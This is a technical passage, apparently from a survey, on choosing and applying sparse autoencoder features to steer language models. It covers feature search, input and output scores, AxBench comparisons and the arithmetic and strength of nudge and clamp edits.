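For the activation search, they ran a language classifier on the texts on which each feature was most active. If more of the texts were in French than in any other language, for example, they counted the feature as French. This search produced many features, mostly in the later layers, and gave little indication of which to use. They therefore searched Neuronpedia's descriptions for the names of the languages and chose one feature per language from the results for steering.

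They tested these features by prompting the model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming the language. The table gives the share of 100 outputs that were in the intended language. It also gives the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation and normally runs from 0 to 100.

| Language | Layer of the feature | Outputs in the intended language | BLEU |
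|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 20 | 77% | 0.6 |
| French | 20 | 74% | 0.5 |
| Chinese | 20 | 74% | 0.2 |
| German | 23 | 14% | 0.4 |
| Japanese | 23 | 4% | 0.1 |

The same kind of search found all five features, but only three reliably changed the language. Those three were all in layer 20, but with one feature per language, there is no way to tell whether the layer, the language or the particular feature made the difference. Even the successful edits produced very poor translations, judging by their BLEU scores, and the sample outputs were often barely coherent. Zwirner and colleagues suspected that the model's small size was part of the reason.

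The study doesn't show which search is better, because the researchers steered only with features from the description search. The two searches also share a source of error, since Neuronpedia's descriptions come from the same strongly activating texts that the classifier was given. The classifier assessed each text as a whole, even if the feature was active on only a few words, and Zwirner and colleagues suggest giving those words more weight.

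Neither search found a feature for English. Nearly all features are active on English text, so this activity is weak evidence that a feature represents English. The same problem would affect a search for any quality that most of the sample texts share.

### Reading the candidates

After any of these searches, someone has to decide which candidates to use. Neuronpedia has a page for each feature that shows the texts that activate it most, the tokens it promotes and how often it is active, and includes a box for testing new text. A person can quickly reject a feature described as "formal dress and etiquette" when the request is about writing, and can check whether a promising description fits the examples.

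A language model can also choose features from search results. In a small test with ten requests, Llama 3.3 70B chose three of the ten best matches from Goodfire's search for each request and set their strengths. On the 70B model, the resulting edits generally changed behaviour more and harmed coherence less than those of Auto Steer, which Goodfire's *Quickstart* presents as a way to select and adjust features automatically. The test can't show whether Llama chose better features, because Llama also set the strengths.

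An agent that sees only ten descriptions can spot irrelevant matches, but it can't tell whether a description is accurate or find features that the search missed. It would be more useful if it could also reword the request, look at neighbouring features and test features on its own sentences.

### Missing features and near-duplicates

A ranked search returns its top ten results even when none of them is a good match, and the user may assume the first one is the right feature. The feature they want may not exist. The largest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Rarer concepts generally need larger SAEs. When a concept has no feature of its own, several broader features can still represent it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but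 a search for the city's name might return neither.

Sometimes the provider has removed the feature. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features in its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% of those in its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, including both dead features and ones it considered harmful. Someone trying to suppress violent content might therefore have found the relevant features missing.

A search can also return too many matches. Goodfire often found "echo" features that were active on similar inputs. It reported that boosting one was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour frequently required suppressing several. A user who wants to suppress a behaviour should therefore look for similar features even if the first result seems perfect. Goodfire also tested whether its descriptions capture the differences between features that would look nearly identical in search results.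 It gave a language model one description and four examples, one from the described feature and three from features with similar descriptions, and asked it to pick the right example.

Near-duplicates also cause trouble for contrastive search, because features that represent almost the same thing can have very different scores. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) first tested whether the highest-scoring features were the best for steering. On Gemma 2 2B, they kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random selection from those ranked roughly 50th to 150th. Some of the 32 random selections worked better than the original top 100. A few would probably have done so by luck, so this alone is fairly weak evidence.

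Liu and colleagues start with the highest-scoring features and add others whose decoder directions are similar, giving less weight to those that are less similar. They applied this to four contrastive methods, on three tasks and two models, and the average success rate rose in all 24 comparisons. The gains ranged from 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, and most were below 2. Adding similar features seems worthwhile, but it makes only a modest difference when the edit already uses many features.

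### Right words, wrong behaviour

A feature's description can match a request perfectly even though boosting the feature does something else. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a Qwen feature that activated most strongly on disclaimers in which the model says it is an AI. A user who wanted more of these disclaimers would naturally boost it. Without boosting, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity, but boosting the feature to a high strength reduced that to zero. At half that strength, the model often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of those replies were fully coherent.

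Requests for a style are especially prone to this kind of mismatch, because most descriptions name a topic or a type of word. Goodfire found that many of the features that most influenced a reply, including some that seem to indicate its style, were active on punctuation or on the special tokens that mark chat turns. The describing model usually labelled them as features for those tokens. An example in the invented catalogue above would be the feature for the start of the assistant's reply, which ranked last for both requests.

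Contrastive search doesn't use the description, so it can find such a feature if the texts include the chat markers and the scoring method accounts for activation size. Some styles also have an obvious feature of their own. *Qwen-Scope* reports one for classical Chinese that shifted the continuation of a modern story into a classical literary style.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, wanted to control how a model reasons, for instance by making it go back and correct a mistake. They argue that it is difficult to write pairs of texts that differ in only one reasoning strategy, and that a feature may be strongly active without controlling the strategy. So they searched for features by their effect on the model's output. For each strategy, they listed the words that appear most often when a model uses it, then calculated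 which tokens each feature promotes. They kept a feature if at least two of its top ten tokens were on the list and it promoted each of them strongly enough.

This search directly examines what a feature makes the model more likely to write, and it needs neither descriptions nor pairs of texts. Like other methods that rely on lists of promoted tokens, it will probably miss features for qualities such as formality. But it takes little compute, because a single matrix multiplication covers every feature. It reduced a catalogue of 65,536 features to a few dozen, few enough to test one by one.

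## Choosing features that change the output

Even a feature with an accurate description and convincing examples may have no useful effect when a user boosts it. Much of the evidence on how to avoid such features comes from the AxBench benchmark, on which SAEs did badly, and from researchers who argued that SAEs would have done well with better-chosen features.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well different methods can make a model include a given concept in its replies. It compares SAE features with prompting, fine-tuning and several other kinds of steering. The concepts come from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of SAE features, 500 for each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each concept came with the feature it described, so the SAE method needed no search.

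For each concept, they drew ten ordinary instructions and had the model answer them while they added the feature's decoder direction to its activations. They tried 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to pick the best one, and measured the result on the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for whether it included the concept (C), whether it was related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

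score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

This score also runs from 0 to 2, and it is zero if any of the ratings is zero. An edit therefore scores zero if it is too weak for the concept to appear, or so strong that the reply ignores the instruction or becomes incoherent.

Jørgensen and Hansen give examples from their own use of AxBench. With a feature for alcohol boosted, Gemma 2 9B correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. The reply scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for 1.5 overall. With a feature for China boosted, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That reply scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. AxBench rewards a model for working a topic into replies where it may not belong, which is a reasonable test of control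 but not quite what most users want.

The table gives the average scores for Gemma 2 9B. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the model's activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for each concept. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. All four methods used up to 144 example texts per concept. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction.

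| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature matched by description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting scored far higher than the other methods, and the SAE features scored less than a third as much as LoRA. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions partly explain the SAE features' low scores. Neuronpedia's descriptions often name particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and a feature can't score well if the judge checks for the wrong thing.

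The last row of the table shows the results of a test of this explanation. Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used the labelled examples to find the feature that best separated texts with each concept from texts without it. They measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher activation than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. At layer 20, the new features raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.924 but did not improve steering, where the score went from 0.191 to 0.186.

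Linear probes, which learn a direction for classifying texts, have this problem too. Across the four layers, the probes Wu and colleagues trained had an average AUROC of 0.940, among the best of any method, but their average steering score was 0.098, compared with 0.165 for the SAE features.

### Input and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that AxBench had tested many features that could never have worked. They proposed two scores to distinguish features that mainly recognise something in the text from features that mainly influence what comes next. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most directly promotes, found as in VocabProj.

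The input score measures whether a feature promotes the same tokens that activate it. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature was strongly active and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the set of these tokens and L is the list of 20 promoted tokens, then:

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

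For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a strong boost to the feature. In each case they found the most likely next token among those in L, with probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of size V:

P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P(with the boost) − P(without it)

The rank term hardly matters for features that score well. A token with a probability of 1% can't rank below 100th, and Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the rank term for such a token is at least 0.9996. An output score of 0.8 therefore means roughly that one of the feature's tokens has an 80% chance of coming next after the boost.

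Two features of Gemma 2 2B illustrate the difference. The first, in layer 8, is active on forms of the word "primary", which are also at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.822, and its output score is 0.000005. Arad and colleagues boosted it while the model continued the sentence "She saw a". The boost had no visible effect at low strength. At medium strength the model wrote about a teacher, and at high strength it repeated "school". The activation at each token helps the model predict the next token, so an edit that represents the current word as "primary" makes "school" a natural continuation. A user who boosted the feature to get the word "primary" would not get it, even if the feature's description were accurate.

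The other feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808, and its top tokens are all forms of "hair". At the best strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". At a higher strength, it just repeated "hair", so even a good output feature needs a suitable strength.

Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were usually low, perhaps because features there do intermediate work that isn't tied to the current token or the next one. These results suggest searching later layers for features that change the output, although in AxBench, SAE features from layer 31 did slightly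 worse than those from layer 20.

A few features had high input and output scores, and boosting them tended to produce an unexpected word, one that completes a common phrase beginning with the feature's top token. Boosting a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", and boosting one for "mission" produced "statement". Both words were also on the features' token lists, but lower down. For requests about a particular word, the safest choice is probably a feature with a high output score and a low input score.

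Like other measures based on lists of promoted tokens, the output score tends to miss features for qualities such as formality. It also depends on a single prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes features that have a similar, reusable effect across contexts from features whose effects vary too much to summarise compactly. A feature of the second kind might score well after "In my experience," and do something else in a business email, so it is sensible to test a feature on a few prompts that resemble the intended use.

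### How much filtering helps

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by having the models continue 50 sentence openings. Without filtering, continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the boosted feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But this test is close to circular, since the output score already measures whether boosting a feature makes those tokens more likely.

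AxBench is more independent, because its judge looks for the concept in the description. Arad and colleagues ran the steering test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped concepts whose features had low output scores:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

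They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench's results, and 0.546 is 2.9 times the original 0.191. However, their score at layer 20 was already 0.293 before filtering, and this higher starting point accounts for 29% of the total gain. At layer 31, the higher starting point accounts for 75% of the gain, and filtering only raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the starting point was higher because they used different instructions or because judge models are inconsistent. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. They also combined the ratings in a different order, which may matter more. Wu and colleagues calculated a score for each reply and then averaged the scores, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five replies and then took the harmonic mean of those averages.

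Averaging the ratings across replies before computing the score never gives a lower result than scoring each reply first, and it can give a much higher one. Suppose one reply includes the concept but ignores the instruction (ratings of 2, 0 and 2), and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept (0, 2 and 2). Each reply scores zero, so their average score is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2, although neither reply succeeded.

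The scores for the other methods came from AxBench, so the claim that filtered SAE features nearly match LoRA (0.546 against 0.602) compares results from different tests. Even by those scores, ReFT-r1 was the best steering method at layer 20, and the SAE features reached 87% of its score. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered features is more reliable because both went through the same test. Filtering helped clearly at layer 20 and modestly at layer 31.

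Filtering provides that benefit by removing low scores from the average, without improving any individual feature. If two of ten concepts score 1.0 and the other eight score 0.1, the average is 0.28. Dropping the eight weak concepts raises it to 1.0, but someone who asked for one of them is no better off. A tool could at most warn that person that it has no suitable feature and suggest a prompt instead.

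It therefore matters how many of the 500 concepts per layer remained after filtering, but Arad and colleagues don't report the number. In their random sample from all layers, a minimum score of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The result of 0.546 used a minimum of 0.1 at a layer just before the middle of the model, where output scores are usually low, so it is probably based on a small minority of the concepts.

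The output score might be more useful for choosing between several features that match the same request. Arad and colleagues couldn't test this on AxBench, because the benchmark pairs each concept with only one feature. Their calculation took about six seconds per feature on one GPU, so scoring a shortlist of ten would take about a minute, and scoring a catalogue of 16,000 would take more than a day.

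### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with labels written by people. They used Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts by topic, such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag.

For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active. They treated a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post had the tag, and chose the threshold that made the predictions most accurate. Their measure of accuracy was a version of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

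F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts correctly predicted to have the tag, FP the number wrongly predicted to have it, and FN the number of tagged posts that the feature missed. In the ordinary F1 score, w is 1. Jørgensen and Hansen used a calibrated version:

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the share of posts that have the tag, and π₀ is a constant, which they set to 0.001. Calibration makes scores comparable between common and rare tags, and such a small π₀ makes false positives very costly. If 5% of posts have a tag, each false positive counts about 53 times. This can change which feature gets the label, as in an invented example with 10,000 posts, 500 of them tagged "baseball":

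| Feature (invented) | TP | FP | FN | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| team sports | 300 | 10 | 200 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| baseball innings | 200 | 0 | 300 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The broader feature has the higher ordinary score because it finds more of the tagged posts, but the other feature has the higher calibrated score because it is never active enough on other posts to produce a false match.

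Jørgensen and Hansen ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001. They then kept the 50 best tag-feature pairs for each of 11 forums at each of two layers of Gemma 2 9B. They ran these pairs through AxBench with 20 instructions each and chose a separate strength for every pair. Wu and colleagues had also chosen a strength for each concept, so this step alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

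The features for several forums had average scores close to AxBench's figure for LoRA but below prompting. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions and got low scores, similar to those in AxBench. An easier test is therefore a less likely explanation for their gain than for Arad and colleagues' gain.

Easier concepts probably explain some of the improvement. Prompting also scored higher with the forum tags than with the Neuronpedia descriptions, perhaps because "baseball" is easier for the model to interpret than a long description of a text pattern. But steering improved more than prompting on the concept rating, and the gap between them mostly closed, so the simpler labels can't explain all of it.

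The output score made only a modest difference. Even without it, the features Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones when both groups kept their Neuronpedia descriptions. This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features by detection didn't help. The results probably differ because AxBench needed a feature for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the strongest matches between any tag and any feature. Their method also favours features that are active through much of a post, which are more likely to represent the post's topic than a single word.

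The selection was even stricter than Arad and colleagues' filtering. At most 550 pairs remained at each layer, from an SAE with about 131,000 features, or less than 0.5%. The remaining labels were mostly topics, so someone who wants formal prose would need a collection of texts labelled by style.

Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach, so the result may depend on the model or its SAEs. They also found that the judge sometimes scored steering too low. When they boosted a feature labelled "spain", for example, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it zero for the concept. Despite their results, they call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and consider prompting more practical for ordinary use.

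### Interpretability scores as a guide

A user who can't run these tests might choose features whose descriptions have high scores. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability predicts steering success. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, across five SAE types and six sparsity levels. For each SAE, they scored automatic descriptions of 100 features with a detection test like Paulo and colleagues', and measured how well the features steered the model with an AxBench-style test.

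Kendall's τ measures how closely the SAEs' average interpretability and steering scores agree, by comparing every pair of SAEs. It is 1 if the more interpretable SAE in every pair steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no overall tendency. Here τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active features per token (0.54) and disappeared among those with 520 or more.

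Interpretability was less useful for choosing features within an SAE. When Wang and colleagues kept only the most interpretable tenth of the features, the average steering score fell by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and 19% on Gemma 2 9B, and rose by 10% on Qwen. One Gemma feature, for the symbol "pi" in mathematical expressions, had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of zero. When that feature was boosted, the model continued the prompt "I heard that" with a sentence about people living with their own thoughts.

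Some features showed the opposite pattern, but these examples are less convincing. One had an interpretability score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32. Its description was "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", which fits almost any text. The judge could easily find that concept in a reply the edit had barely affected, and AxBench doesn't subtract the score an unedited reply would get. Vague descriptions may therefore have raised some steering scores and weakened their measured link with interpretability.

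Wang and colleagues also proposed their own way of choosing features, which measures how much a boost changes the model's confidence in its next token. In the version they preferred, p is the probability of the most likely token:

ΔC = log p(without the boost) − log p(with the boost)

If a boost raises the highest probability from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −1.39. They ranked features by the size of this change in either direction, since a boost that makes the model much less certain also shows that the feature has an effect. They compared the resulting features with those that the output score selected:

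| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Both methods helped on all three models, which supports Arad and colleagues' main point with different SAEs and a different model family. Comparing the scores in the table directly, the new method beats the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. Wang and colleagues report a larger advantage, 52.52%, because they subtract one method's percentage gain over no selection from the other's. The output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE type.

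The gains over no selection are probably overstated as well. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features, some containing only a handful, and kept the group that steered best. The best of several small groups will usually beat the overall average even if the groups are chosen at random. As in the other studies, the average after selection also leaves out every concept whose feature they dropped.

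Another drawback of change in confidence is that it ignores *which* token becomes more likely. A feature that made the model almost certain to write a comma would rank highly. A user can identify features that do nothing with this measure, but would still have to check that a strong feature does what they asked for.

Among the features chosen this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to a Kendall's τ of 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues think this is because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but not control over the output. Across the 90 SAEs, those that reconstructed activations more faithfully tended to steer slightly worse.

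### Statistical rankings

Contrastive searches also rely on detection. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tested whether coefficients calculated from activations predict the effects of editing the model. The largest coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effects of steering along the same directions. Depending on the setting, the coefficient had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, so a user who relied on it could easily boost a direction they should suppress. An attribution score, which estimates the effect of an edit on the output, had the right sign in all 380 cases and was almost exactly the right size.

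Editing more of the ranked features doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues, whose neighbour-based method adds features with similar decoder directions, varied the number of features in an edit from 100 to 1,500. Success usually rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell. In a separate test on reducing toxic language with Gemma 2 2B, making the list ten times longer lowered the success rate for all four ranking methods by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Features further down the list seem to have little effect or to work against the goal.

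Adding neighbours worked better than adding random features. In the same test, Liu and colleagues started from a core of high-ranking features and filled the remaining places either with their neighbours or with random features from the same part of the ranking. Neighbours gave a higher success rate with all four methods, by 2.0 to 6.1 points. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, adding neighbours improved 11 of 12 results, although most gains were below 1.5 points.

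Some of the features selected for reducing toxicity had descriptions with no obvious connection to it. The highest-ranked feature's description was about creativity and personal expression in arts and design, and the third's was about medical test results. The fourth, for strong frustration or anger, was an obvious match. One of its neighbours was a feature for profanity, with a cosine similarity of only 0.20, while a feature for discussions of values in relationships had a neighbour for programming errors with a similarity of 0.44. The descriptions may be wrong, or features with similar directions may have quite different meanings. Either way, a neighbour is worth testing separately before adding it to an edit.

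## Boosting and suppressing a feature

After choosing a feature, a user still has to decide how to change it, by how much and on which tokens. Small differences in these choices matter. For example, with one feature at a strength of 8, Llama 3.1 8B claimed to be a large metal structure, but at 11 it answered the same question with gibberish.

### The arithmetic of an edit

A nudge is the simple addition introduced earlier, with d_f as the decoder direction of feature f:

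h' = h + αd_f

A clamp sets the feature's activation to α. Researchers usually describe this as a detour through the SAE: encode h, replace z_f with α, decode the result, and add back the reconstruction error e = h − x̂, which is the part of the activation that the SAE missed. The decoder just adds up the features' contributions, so replacing z_f with α changes the reconstruction by (α − z_f)d_f. Everything else cancels:

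h' = x̂ + (α − z_f)d_f + e

h' = x̂ + (α − z_f)d_f + (h − x̂)

h' = h + (α − z_f)d_f

A clamp is therefore a nudge whose size depends on how active the feature is. Ablation is the case α = 0, which subtracts z_f d_f from the activation. A negative α subtracts a larger multiple of d_f.

An invented example with two-dimensional activations makes this concrete. Suppose h = (3, 1) and the SAE has two features, f with decoder direction d_f = (1, 0) and g with d_g = (0.6, 0.8). Each feature's detector is the same as its decoder direction, and there are no offsets. Then:

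z_f = 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3

z_g = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

Clamping f to 8 adds 5 units of d_f and gives h' = (8, 1). Ablating f subtracts 3 units and gives h' = (0, 1). Both edits also change the output of g's detector, because the two directions overlap.

In the same example, leaving e out of the edit gives the wrong activation. The reconstruction is 3(1, 0) + 2.6(0.6, 0.8) = (4.56, 2.08), so e = (−1.56, −1.08). Without e, clamping f to 8 gives (9.56, 2.08) instead of (8, 1), and ablating f gives (1.56, 2.08) instead of (0, 1). Even clamping f to 3, the value it already has, moves the activation from (3, 1) to (4.56, 2.08). This kind of error affects every token that passes through the SAE, whatever the edit. Real SAEs reconstruct activations better than this one, but GPT-4 lost a great deal of its ability when it ran on reconstructions alone.

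Most careful methods avoid the problem in one of two ways. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds the reconstruction error back after decoding, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) skips decoding and adds the decoder direction straight to the activation. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamped 20 features in Qwen 2.5 7B and rebuilt the residual stream through the decoder. It also ran the same procedure on random features. This control is important in such a design because the effects of poor reconstruction could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the chosen features.

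### Nudges and clamps on different tokens

A nudge of 5 and a clamp to 8 have the same effect on h = (3, 1), but not on tokens where f has a different activation. The table extends the example to a token where f is inactive and one where its activation is 10.

| Edit | h = (0, 1) | h = (3, 1) | h = (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge by 5 | (5, 1) | (8, 1) | (15, 1) |
| Clamp to 8 | (8, 1) | (8, 1) | (8, 1) |
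| Clamp to at least 8 | (8, 1) | (8, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Ablate | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Clamp to −5 | (−5, 1) | (−5, 1) | (−5, 1) |
| Clamp to −5 only where active | (0, 1) | (−5, 1) | (−5, 1) |

In the last column, the clamp to 8 *lowers* the feature, although the user presumably wanted to boost it. To avoid this, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) used nudges, which always push in the same direction. But a nudge pushes the feature furthest past its normal range where the feature is already strong. A clamp that sets only a minimum avoids both problems.

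Removing a direction is also slightly different from ablating a feature. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes directional ablation, which removes everything in the activation that lies along d:

h' = h − (h · d)d

In the example, this also gives (0, 1). But if f had a JumpReLU threshold of 4, its activation on h = (3, 1) would be zero. Ablating the feature would then change nothing, while directional ablation would still remove the 3 units. Directional ablation is more thorough, but it also removes whatever other features contribute along the same direction.

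Neuronpedia offers two alternatives to its default nudge. One multiplies the part of the activation along the feature's direction by the strength, and the other caps that part at the strength. For h = (3, 1), a strength of 2 gives (5, 1) with the default, (6, 1) with multiplication and (2, 1) with the cap.

### Scales of strength

Raw strength is the number that multiplies the decoder direction. If the direction has length 1, as in many SAEs, this number is also the length of the vector the edit adds. Raw values vary widely between studies. Duan used a strength of 1, Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 on Gemma 2 9B, and *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* tried values from 10 to 15,000.

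A multiple of the feature's maximum activation adapts to features that normally run at different levels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) writes this version of the nudge as:

h' = h + α z_max d

Here z_max is the highest activation observed on a collection of texts, so the scale depends on which texts the researchers used. The choice of texts made little difference for the AxBench features. When Wu and colleagues took the maximum from their own evaluation data instead of Neuronpedia, the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.152.

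Another option is to compare the edit with the activation it modifies:

relative strength = |α| ‖d‖ / ‖h‖

Comparing an edit's strength with the length of a typical activation shows whether the edit is likely to overwhelm everything else at that position. In Llama 3.1 8B, that length is roughly equal to the layer number, so a raw strength of 8 is about half the typical length at layer 15 but more than twice the typical length at layer 3. *Look Before You Steer* reports a length of about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, where the same strength would be about a tenth of the typical length.

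Goodfire's retired service set feature strength on a scale from −1 to 1. That is convenient for a slider, but you can't compare a setting of 0.5 with a strength from another tool without knowing how large an edit that setting produced.

Edits of equal length can have different effects. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) transferred a group of 12 grammatical features between sentences in Llama 3.1 8B to make the model prefer "are" to "is" or the reverse. They compared the usual edit with one that used the same features but calculated their activations by a different method. When they scaled the second edit to the same total length as the first, it failed in 11 of the 175 cases where the first had succeeded, and succeeded in one where the first had failed.

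They then matched the edits by their effect on the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(t) log(p₀(t) / p(t))

The sum runs over every possible next token t, with p₀ as its probability before the edit and p as its probability after. When the two edits were matched on this measure, they gave the same result on all 304 inputs. But on 24 examples about "himself" and "herself" in Gemma 2 2B, matching the length separately at each token gave closer agreement than matching KL. KL matching also requires running the model on the input, so it is more useful for comparing edits fairly than for choosing a strength in advance.

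### Which tokens to edit

The Golden Gate Claude researchers applied their edits at every token. Jørgensen and Hansen also did this, and included the marker at the start of the text. Neuronpedia has a checkbox that controls whether an edit applies to special tokens, such as this marker and those that begin a chat turn. This setting could matter for style, since some features that affect style are active mainly on these tokens.

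Editing a feature at every token has a cumulative effect because the model's output becomes part of its input. Once a boosted feature has produced a few mentions of a bridge, those mentions activate the feature further. A nudge adds the same amount to this rising activation, while a clamp holds the activation steady.

The edit can also be limited in time. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) studies editing only the prompt's tokens, so the model writes its reply without further interference. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) weakens the edit with each token, for example when steering a model to answer in German. This seems sensible for choosing a language, because a reply that begins in German will tend to continue in German. A concept that should recur throughout a long reply may need a steadier edit.

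### An Eiffel Tower version of Golden Gate Claude

A 2025 attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with an open model shows how hard it is to choose a strength. The experimenters used an Eiffel Tower feature from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77. Ten times the maximum activation had worked for the Golden Gate Bridge feature and would have meant a strength of about 48 here, but strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

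The right strength also depended on the prompt. At strength 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as though it were a metal structure, but its ideas for starting a business showed no obvious effect. At strength 11, the business ideas clearly mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive nonsense.

The experimenters tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts to find the best compromise, and had a judge model rate the outputs on AxBench's three scales, each from 0 to 2. Weak edits had no effect. As the strength rose, the model mentioned the tower more often, but fluency and relevance fell abruptly, and at still higher strengths it wrote strings such as "E E E E". The best strength was about half the length of a typical activation at that layer, or about twice the feature's recorded maximum, and only a narrow range around it was useful.

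On 400 new prompts, this setting had average ratings of 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The average overall score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 when the experimenters simply instructed the model to mention the tower. The three average ratings make the edit look more dependable than it was. Any reply with no zero rating has an overall score of at least 1, so at least 56% of the replies must have received a zero on at least one of the three ratings.

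Clamping the feature at the same strength increased mentions of the tower without reducing fluency or relevance. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty for repeated tokens then made the text more fluent. The experimenters suggested that clamping prevents extreme activations, or that it counteracts other features that respond to the edit by suppressing the tower, but they didn't test either explanation.

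AxBench found the opposite. Wu and colleagues compared adding and clamping on the same 500 concepts per layer:

| Edit | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Clamp | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |
| Clamp to a minimum | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

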